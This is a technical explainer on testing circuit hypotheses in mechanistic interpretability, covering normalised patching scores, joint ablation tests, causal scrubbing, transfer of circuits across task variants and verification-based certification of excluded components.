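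To rule components out, researchers also need to draw the random sets only from the excluded components, because sets drawn from all components test whether the chosen ones are special, not whether the excluded ones do little. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between two training stages of Tulu-3-8B to find out why later training made the model more suggestible. Swapping six chosen layers moved the model roughly two-thirds of the way to the other stage's behaviour. Some random sets of six layers did just as well, but they happened to include layer 17, which contains an important head. The researchers then drew 20 new sets that avoided the layers they already thought important, and every set moved the model less than 30% of the way.

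The jet classifier shows that a high score can be weak evidence for a circuit. When *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* zeroed the ten heads outside its circuit, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet) fell from 0.979 to 0.953. The study describes the result as 97.3% of full performance, but random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the circuit keeps about 94%. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of 200 did at least as well as the circuit.

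Those 200 sets allow a hypothesis test. If the circuit were no better than a random set, it would rank this high about 4% of the time, so it probably is better. *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark, cites a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues, who applied formal hypothesis tests to circuits, as part of an effort to establish whether circuits are sensible objects at all. But a low probability supports choosing the six heads without supporting the exclusion of the other ten. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. If 4% of them perform as well as the circuit, about 320 sets do, and many of those must contain heads that the study excluded.

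### Dividing by too small a gap

The normalised effect relies on the counterfactual removing the behaviour, because it is calculated by dividing by the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs. The counterfactual in the jet study didn't remove the behaviour, because it replaced each jet's particles with those of another jet from the same batch. Half the jets in the data come from top quarks, so the replacement often looked just as much like a top jet. The mean logit difference, which is higher the more the model favours "top quark", rose from 0.021 on the clean runs to 0.089 on the counterfactual runs, so the gap was −0.068.

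This changes the meaning of the direct effects that the section on path patching described. The study inserted clean activations into the counterfactual run and computed

effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

The study takes head 0.1's score of +4.25 as a sign that it is the main source of the top-quark signal. That score implies a patched logit difference of 0.089 − 4.25 × 0.068, or −0.20, so inserting the head's clean output shifted the model away from answering "top quark". Head 1.1 scored −2.95, which implies a patched difference of 0.29, so its clean output shifted the model towards that answer. From these logit differences alone, one might describe the two heads the other way round.

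The gap is also tiny. Elsewhere, the study reports mean logit differences of about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for background jets. The clean mean is only 0.021, probably because it averages over both kinds of jet and they largely cancel. With so small a gap, a cut-off of 0.02 corresponds to a change of 0.0014 in the logit difference, compared with 0.14 for the gap of 7.0 in the opening example.

The study repeated the test by swapping whole jets and found the same signs with smaller scores, such as +3.78 for head 0.1. It attributes the smaller scores to a smaller gap, but dividing by a smaller number makes a score larger, so the raw effects must have shrunk by a larger factor than the gap did. The matching signs also provide less confirmation than they appear to, because the gap was negative in both tests. Adding random noise did make the model confidently answer "background", but the noisy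 inputs were unlike any real jet. A better counterfactual would replace top jets with real background jets and average over the top jets only.

The researchers never patched the ten excluded heads, so the study's chart of direct effects gives them a value of zero only by convention.

Small gaps also distort scores for single prompts. Wu and colleagues measured a circuit's error as a fraction of the full model's change between the two prompts. On one prompt, the error was 0.27 with 31 connections but rose to about 80 for a larger circuit. The worst scores came mostly from prompts where the full model's change was close to zero. The raw difference between circuit and model tended to be larger on the other prompts. They conclude that extreme scores are mostly harmless artefacts of dividing by such small changes. Reporting the raw difference alongside the ratio lets readers check this.

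### Replacing every excluded head at once

The formula for the effect of one head also works for everything a researcher has excluded, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the result the average unexplained effect. To put it on a scale, they divide it by the total effect, which is the average effect of replacing the whole input:

proportion explained = 1 − unexplained / total

The proportion is 100% if replacing the excluded parts changes nothing, and 0% if it does as much damage as replacing everything. It can also be negative.

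A large total can make a poor hypothesis look good. Suppose d measures the change in loss, where loss is the negative log probability of the correct token. The loss is 0.1 on the clean prompt and 10 on the counterfactual, where the model gives another name nearly all the probability. A circuit that splits the probability evenly between the two names has a loss of about 0.7. It explains 1 − 0.6 / 9.9, or 94%, of the total, although it can't do the task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess in such cases.

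Faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues defined it in 2022, compares averages instead. F(M) is the full model's mean logit difference on the indirect object task, and F(C) is the mean when they ablate everything outside the circuit C:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46

The gap is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Because the averaging comes before the comparison, prompts on which the circuit does too well can cancel out those on which it does badly. Miller and colleagues found that this happens, with scores for the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points.

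A joint test also depends on code that replaces every head. The jet study zeroed pairs of heads and reported how far the logit difference fell. In all four pairs from the same layer, the drop equals the one from zeroing the weaker head alone, to within rounding. For instance, heads 0.1 and 0.2 cause drops of about 1.51 and 0.73 individually and 0.73 together. This looks more like a bug in which the second mask overwrote the first, so that the code removed only one head, than a sign that the heads can replace each other, which is how the study interprets it. If the heads could replace each other, zeroing both should cause a larger drop than the two separate drops combined.

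### Restoring paths to two induction heads

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used joint tests to correct their own exclusions of heads in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads, which copy the token they attend to, so after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" they make "athan" more likely.

In the simplest account, they rely only on head 0.0, a previous-token head, and the other seven heads in the first layer do not contribute.

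To test this, the researchers replaced every excluded path into the two induction heads with its value on an unrelated text and measured the absolute change in loss on each next token. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts. Replacing all paths through the two heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average, which they took as the total effect.

| Paths left clean | Values | Queries | Keys | All inputs |
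|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adding what first-layer heads read at the relevant token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Adding recent tokens, in a window of three | | | | 55.2% |
| Adding head 1.5's second function | | | | 73.5% |

The first three columns show the results of testing one input at a time and leaving the others clean. Each version of the simplest account explains about half the effect or more, but all three together explain only 28.2%. A researcher who had only tested the inputs separately would have overestimated how much the simplest account explains.

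The next two rows restore paths through the excluded first-layer heads. Several of these heads attend partly to the current token and write a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads evidently read. Others, particularly head 0.6, attend to several recent tokens, which lets the induction heads match a longer phrase instead of a single token.

To find out what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens. One article mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the full model predicted "Folk", while the patched model did better on "Jazz" because it was worse at induction. But the patched model did worse on repeated words such as "Newport" itself. The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them.

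To do this, the head needs to know which token is at each earlier position. The account of induction had excluded the paths that carry this information to the head's keys, and restoring them raised the proportion explained to 73.5%. Results on narrower datasets fit this explanation. Before this last step, the hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps, but only 46% where repeating any earlier token helps.

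The joint test therefore showed that some exclusions were wrong, even though they had seemed reasonable from the attention patterns. It left 26.5% of the effect unexplained, so some of the remaining exclusions are probably wrong too.

### Completeness and minimality

If an excluded head does the same job as one in the circuit, a joint test won't reveal it, because the head in the circuit keeps working. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked whether the circuit and the full model stay alike after damage. For any set K of components in the circuit, they defined

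incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The two runs differ only in whether the excluded components are active, so the score measures what those components contribute, positively or negatively, once K is removed. If K is empty, the score equals the faithfulness gap of 0.46.

A circuit is complete if this score is small for every set K. With 26 heads there are 67 million possible sets, so the researchers tested only some of them. They removed random sets, then whole classes such as all the copying heads, and the scores stayed small. Then they built sets greedily, adding whichever component raised the score most, and found scores of up to 3.09. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so after some sets are removed, the excluded components can make a difference almost as large as the whole behaviour.

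A greedy search looks for the worst case, and the sets it found combined heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret. The circuit therefore fails the strictest version of the test, but this is not evidence that the excluded heads do much in normal use.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads or the two that push against the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured excluding 13 more heads. But when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed from both the full model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The greedy search, however, found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

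Minimality concerns the heads that researchers keep. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality(v) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every component in the circuit passed with at least 1% of the model's logit difference, or about 0.036. Choosing K carefully makes passing easier, so the requirement is weak.

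### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check where information flows but not what that information is. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test of both. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph and states which part of the model corresponds to each step. The algorithm then makes every replacement the hypothesis allows and checks whether average performance stays the same.

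Suppose a model receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D combines the two answers. Component C and the third number don't matter. This allows two kinds of replacement:

- A can take its activation from any input that gives the same answer. On the input (5, 6, 7), it can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
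- C can take its activation from any input at all. So can any path the hypothesis calls irrelevant, such as the one from the third number to A.

If A also detected whether the first number was above 6, swapping 5 and 8 could change the output and count against the hypothesis. Ordinary joint tests would not detect this because they don't intervene on A.

Suppose, for example, someone claimed that the four steering heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit carry only the position of the repeated name. To test this with causal scrubbing, we could replace the heads' activations with those from any sentence that has the repeated name in the same position. The earlier experiment with unrelated names made this replacement, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the claim would fail.

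Path patching gives every excluded path the same counterfactual input, but causal scrubbing can give each its own. Separate inputs make it harder for two excluded heads with opposite effects to cancel, because their activations no longer come from the same prompt. They also create more combinations of activations that the model would never normally produce, so the test may fail because of those combinations rather than because of a wrongly excluded head. Chan and colleagues warn that passing the test doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is good.

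### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect object circuit with small changes in method. Scores were lower when they replaced the excluded heads' activations with those from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and scores rose as they averaged over more sentences. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven sentences per template, which is presumably too few to remove all traces of particular names. Other changes, including ablating connections instead of components, raised some scores well above 100%.

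The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%.

A researcher can patch in either direction, noising everything outside the circuit or denoising the circuit itself, but the two test different things. With denoising, later excluded heads can receive the clean outputs of the circuit's heads and pass them on. Only noising cuts the excluded heads off from the clean prompt and so tests whether the model can do without them.

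Even if researchers know exactly how a model works, the right circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so under that ablation the connection isn't part of the circuit, but it is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which erases the positions. When the researchers used the same ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

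*MIB* assigns counterfactuals to every input, so all methods are tested on the same task. Its hidden test set for the indirect object task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, instead of choosing one threshold. The score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

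Random circuits score 0.75 in GPT-2 small, which is what a method would score if its circuits recovered nothing at every size up to half the connections and everything at full size. However, failures in small circuits barely affect the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the connections but everything from 2% upwards would still get a good score, about 0.015. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the smallest circuits, which exclude the most connections, are right.

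The benchmark also shows that measuring each connection exactly doesn't always produce the best circuit. Exact patching gave the best score on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, much worse than the best gradient method's 0.01. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. *MIB* suggests that this may be because exact patching is slow and was run on fewer examples, or because the effects of changing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of changing many together.

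### What a joint test proves about one head

Passing a joint test shows that the circuit is sufficient on the tested prompts, but the excluded heads may still contribute to the behavior. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical components. If the circuit contains three of the five components, those three decide every vote and the circuit passes the test perfectly. The other two have the same function, and the researcher has excluded them only because three already make a majority.

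A circuit can also pass because the effects of two excluded heads cancel out, even though each head matters when the model runs normally. The table shows the results of different tests on an excluded head in four invented cases. "Restoring it" means giving the head its clean activation while all other excluded heads stay replaced.

| What the excluded head does | Replacing it alone | Joint test | Restoring it | Joint test after removing the circuit head with the same function |
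|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no effect | passes | no effect | passes |
| Duplicates a head in the circuit | no effect | passes | no effect | fails |
| Duplicates another excluded head | no effect | fails | clear effect | does not apply |
| Cancels another excluded head | clear effect | passes | clear effect | does not apply |

In practice, a circuit rarely passes perfectly, and the test doesn't show which excluded heads cause the remaining error. Wang and colleagues' circuit left a gap of 0.46. Spread evenly over the 118 excluded heads, that is 0.004 each, but a single head could also account for all of it. That head would then contribute more than ten times the 0.036 that was enough to keep a head in the circuit under the minimality test. The circuit's 87% score therefore can't show that any particular excluded head is less important than the weakest one in the circuit.

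Restoring the excluded heads one at a time would help settle this. In GPT-2 small, it takes 118 additional runs per prompt pair, fewer than the original sweep over all 144 heads.

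## Whether an exclusion holds on other datasets

A joint test checks the excluded heads only on prompts like those used to exclude them. If patching a head changes the answer on one natural pair of prompts, the head matters for at least some inputs, whatever the results on other datasets. It is harder to establish that a head doesn't matter, because that claim covers every input in scope and one counterexample refutes it.

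Sampling can put an upper bound on how common counterexamples are. If a researcher draws n prompt pairs at random from a dataset and none shows an effect above the cut-off, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/n of the pairs in that dataset would. With 100 pairs, the head could still matter on about 3% of the dataset. The bound doesn't apply to prompts that couldn't have been drawn, such as those with another template, more names or rarer words.

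Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by its inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, and make no claims outside the distribution they tested. A path may contribute little only because of some property of that dataset, as with the cancelling paths described earlier, and a wider dataset may lack that property. They also point out that patching could prove a hypothesis correct only by testing every possible input, which is infeasible for a large network.

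Testing every pair of numbers is feasible if the scope is narrow enough. The sentence about an organisation's estimate takes 101 values of N, which gives 10,100 ordered pairs of different numbers. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on every pair would take about 1.45 million runs of a short sentence, which is manageable for such a small model. The result would cover every pair in the range instead of a sample of 100, but only for that sentence.

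An exclusion is specific to the counterfactual prompts as well as the clean ones. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that, on the indirect object task, all four induction heads would drop out of the top 26 if the counterfactual prompts swapped the names symmetrically instead of using three unrelated names, although head 5.5 ranks second with the three-name prompts.

### Testing a circuit on variants of its task

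Running a circuit on new prompts tests whether its exclusions still hold, because everything outside the circuit takes a counterfactual activation. If the circuit still matches the model, the exclusions hold jointly on those prompts. If it doesn't, at least one excluded part of the model matters there.

Rai, Geva and Yao ran this test on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, keeping each task's rule but changing its complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) or domain (single letters instead of names). For each variant, they used EAP-IG to score connections on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones.

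A circuit from variant i fails to transfer to variant j if

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j) > noise floor

Here f is faithfulness, C_i is the circuit found on variant i, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. C_i is compared with the circuit found on variant j, so it isn't penalized when every circuit has low faithfulness on that variant.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
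|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits failed in 100 of 272 transfers, counting each direction separately. That rate mostly reflects entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. Results varied a lot across the other tasks. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence always transferred, while those for the indirect object task rarely transferred in both directions.

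Rai and colleagues found an entity-binding circuit in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object in a list. Its faithfulness fell from 0.93 on those questions to 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who asked only about the first object would have excluded connections that the model needs to answer questions about later ones, even though both sets of questions would normally count as the same task.

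Circuits sometimes transfer only from a harder variant of a task to an easier one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. If that pattern is common, exclusions made on the hardest variant should be the safest.

Some of the 100 failures may instead come from unstable circuit selection. The noise floor comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include the variation that appears when researchers find the circuit again on a new sample, as the previous section described. Researchers could estimate how many failures this instability alone causes by finding two circuits for the same variant and applying the same test to them.

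### Mixed datasets and grouped prompts

A natural response is to pool the variants and find one circuit for all of them. Rai and colleagues examined a more extreme version of this by mixing two tasks in equal parts. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
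| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture matches or beats the specialised circuits on their own tasks. It looks like two partly overlapping circuits that the averaging has joined, since 15% of its connections appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only its scores might take it for a single mechanism that does both tasks.

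An equal mixture does little harm when the goal is to rule out heads, because the circuit keeps most of what either task needs. Unequal mixtures are riskier because averaging can hide a head that matters on only a small share of the prompts, as in the number-range experiment.

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Score every connection separately on each prompt.
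2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that makes up 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these marks, which number about a million per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, to 20 numbers.
4. Cluster prompts with similar numbers.
5. Find a separate circuit for each cluster, using any existing method.

The grouping separated different tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of indirect object and sequence prompts into seven clusters, each containing only one task. Within a task, it worked best on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. At least 87% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits from those clusters also separated clearly by variant in four of the seven pairs, and more weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups did so in two.

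For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many variants each within-task mixture contained, because its own estimate produced too many clusters. The method is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for confirming that a dataset contains only one mechanism. It also depends on gradient scores, so grouping the prompts may not reveal a head that the gradient misses.

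### Templates and prompt families

Wu and colleagues found that even a prompt's template can determine which connections a search selects. They took 1,000 prompts from each task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections between groups. They also found template-dependent circuits on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

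They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. If so, no head could be excluded for the whole task either. But their main comparison measures overlap, and two circuits with few common connections might still work equally well on each other's prompts. They do describe one practical failure, in which they patched a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

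They also tested whether training could force a model to use one circuit for all templates. In small coding models trained to have few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result without counterfactual prompts. They start from a head that attends from one token to another and ask what caused it to attend there. Before the softmax, the match between the two tokens is

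score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. Each stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the score splits into contributions from earlier components. The method divides these contributions further, into separate directions that the head can read. It then removes the most influential ones until the head's attention falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that wrote the removed pieces traces a circuit for a single prompt.

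On the indirect object task, the traced circuits fell into distinct families, which depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same head could receive different information in different families. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many components, but the signals passed between them were often specific to one language.

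A researcher may also make a narrower exclusion, keeping a head in the circuit but ruling out that it carries a certain property. For example, they may conclude that the head carries a name's position and not the name itself. The head can remain important on every template while the property it carries changes, so showing that it matters on other templates isn't enough to extend the exclusion to them. The researcher would need to repeat the experiments that change one property at a time for each template family.

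### Indirect object prompts with extra names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the 2022 indirect object circuit on prompts where its rule of discarding the repeated name should fail. They added "Mary was happy" between the two parts of the sentence, so that both names occur twice. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times. The right answer is still "Mary", but the rule no longer selects it.

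| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model's logit difference falls as "Mary" repeats, but the circuit's hardly does. When "Mary" occurs three times, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's.

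The excluded paths explain the gap. In the original prompts, only "John" repeats, so the duplicate-token heads have no repetition of "Mary" to detect, and paths from "Mary" to those heads had little effect. The circuit therefore leaves them out. In the new prompts, "Mary" repeats too, and the same paths carry that signal to later heads, which lowers the full model's confidence in the answer. Evaluating the original circuit involves ablating these paths, so the later heads receive only the signal about "John". For instance, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

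Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts. It returned the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for the prompts with two occurrences of "Mary" and 20 more for those with three. The new circuits' faithfulness was a little under 0.8.

The exclusions of whole heads therefore held up much better than the exclusions of paths. Some doubt remains because the new circuits still miss more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, and heads with modest effects could account for part of that gap. The new prompts also stay close to the original sentence frame. The order of the names matters, as it did for Franco and colleagues. With two occurrences of each name, the full model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first, may contribute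 to this difference.

The test that Rai and colleagues used counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that outperformed the model, with a faithfulness score above 1, could pass it. Some of their 43 two-way transfers could therefore involve circuits that exclude connections that normally lower the model's performance. To catch such cases, the test would also have to count excesses, for example by using the absolute difference between the circuit's output and the model's.

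Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to monitor deployed models. If a hypothesis explains a behaviour during training but not in deployment, the model may be producing the same output for a different reason, and a monitor could flag this even if the answers look normal.

### Different circuits with the same function

If two datasets yield different circuits, the model may still be doing the same thing on both. A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

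v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = 0

The repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs x2. Keeping only v1 gives x2 on every input, and so does keeping only v2 and v4, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, yet they share no components. A researcher who found one of them would exclude every component of the other.

Exhaustive searches of trained networks give the same result. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, separate from the latter group's work on EAP-IG, that trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every valid explanation. Many networks had several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of each circuit and several algorithms that matched the network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. According to Rai and colleagues, *All Circuits Lead to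 Rome* (2026) shows that language models also have several circuits with little overlap for the same task. That paper counts a prompt as solved if the circuit makes the correct continuation more probable than the incorrect one. More circuits will meet this lenient standard than would match the model's whole output.

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such circuits in the earlier copying experiment, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. The counterfactual replaces the repeated five words with random ones. The researchers drew words from four frequency ranges and from a mixture weighted by frequency, and made three datasets for each of these five sources, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

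In Pythia-1.4b, most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency ranges had nothing to do with word frequency. The overlap between these circuits was 0.366, which made them look specialised, but the overlap between circuits for different samples from the same range was only 0.385.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, they sorted the connections by how many of the five conditions had selected them. The connections found in all five recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found in three or four raised this to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in only one condition scored 0% by themselves. When added to the connections found in all five, they improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

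In another test, which didn't depend on the extracted circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words of one frequency and inserted it into a prompt with words of another frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used words of the same frequency.

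A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt signals that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another signals that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while ablating MLP layers did the opposite, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

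The same procedure found the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more credible. However, this was an easy case because the two mechanisms were deliberately separated, and the method might miss a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

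### Why the transfer results differ

These studies can look contradictory, but they varied different things and used different tests.

| Study | What changed | How the study compared circuits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | complexity, syntax or domain | faithfulness on the other variant | 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways |
| Wu and colleagues | template | overlap of connections | almost no overlap between two groups |
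| Franco and colleagues | name order, wording or language | similarity of traced circuits | distinct families |
| Nainani and colleagues | number of times a name occurs | faithfulness, then a new search | same heads, extra connections |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | word frequency | accuracy gained on other conditions | nearly equal gains |

The two studies' results agree where their tasks are similar. All nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions on sequence completion, which is close to the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Copying the word that followed an earlier match works the same way whichever words appear, whereas tracking people and boxes depends more on their number and their positions in the sentence.

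Studies of subject-verb agreement help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the template. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on this task, keeping the template fixed and varying the frequency of the nouns. Connections specific to one frequency range helped 94% to 99% as much on the other ranges as on their own. Wu and colleagues changed the template and found almost no overlap between some circuits. Random variation can't easily explain this, because circuits within each group of templates did overlap. But Wu and colleagues measured overlap, not transfer, so the circuits might still work on each other's prompts.

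Overlap also predicts transfer poorly in Rai and colleagues' data. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. It was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred neither way, but a researcher couldn't reliably sort pairs into the three groups by overlap.

The choice of transfer test also matters. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rare words, while circuits from rare words scored 92.1% on common ones. Rai and colleagues' test would probably classify this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. That is a reasonable account of the mechanism, but a researcher who applied the smaller circuits' exclusions to rare words would still lose accuracy,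 so an exclusion from one dataset can be unsafe on another even when the model uses the same mechanism for both.

The studies suggest that an exclusion is more likely to hold when a new dataset changes the vocabulary than when it changes the structure. The evidence comes from a few simple tasks, mostly in models from before 2025, so it is a reason to test structural variants first but does not establish a general law.

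### From connections to heads

Most of these results concern connections, so applying them to heads takes some care. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. If we evaluate by connection, one component gets the head's clean output and the other 39 get its counterfactual output. If we evaluate by component, all 40 get the clean output, because the head belongs to the circuit.

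Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this choice can greatly change the score. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added every other outgoing connection from the same components. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it went from about 12% to about 97%. They call this increase inflation and recommend evaluating by connection.

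That advice is right for claims about connections. For ruling out heads, the higher score is the relevant one, because excluding a head removes all its outgoing connections and leaves those of the remaining heads intact. In Pythia-1.4b, the components outside the common core could all be given counterfactual activations with little loss, even though many of the excluded connections mattered. Nainani and colleagues also found that the choice of heads can be sound even when the choice of connections is wrong.

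The attention patterns of the specific heads support this. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, heads that attend from the final position to the answer were concentrated in the common core, and in Pythia-1.4b all 25 were in it. Many of the connections that varied between conditions came from heads that mostly attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

A circuit's failure to transfer is equally hard to translate into a conclusion about heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of the connections has roughly 50 for every head, and most heads probably appear in every such circuit. When one of Rai and colleagues' circuits fails on another variant, the missing connections may all come from heads that were already in it, in which case the failure isn't evidence that a head was wrongly excluded.

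Agreement between circuits is also limited evidence. A circuit includes or excludes a connection at all token positions at once, so two datasets could use the same head at different positions and their circuits would still appear to match. A head can also be outside every circuit the searches return because another head always performs its function, as in the XOR example. Patching the excluded heads on the new variant, both separately and together, with counterfactuals made for that variant, tests the exclusion directly. In GPT-2 small, this takes at most 145 patched runs per pair of prompts, far fewer than another search over connections.

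### Certifying an exclusion

All the tests above check a finite number of prompts and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verification, which can prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a continuous range. They ask for a circuit C that satisfies

‖ f_C(x, α) − f(x) ‖ ≤ δ for every α in the range

Here f(x) is the full network's output, and f_C(x, α) is its output when the excluded components take the values α. The range contains every set of values those components could take for any input in a chosen region. The tolerance δ sets how much the output may change.

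To check this, they join the original network to a copy that contains the circuit. The original processes an input from the region and passes the excluded components' values to the copy, which processes x. The verifier then computes bounds on how far the copy's output can be from the normal output. If the bounds stay within δ, no replacement values from the region can move the output by more than δ. A similar construction covers changes to x with the replacement values fixed.

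They compared the certified search with ordinary searches that replaced excluded components with zeros or averages. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits also met the stricter standard, and how long the certified search took.

| Images | Circuits found with zeros that passed | Circuits found with averages that passed | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
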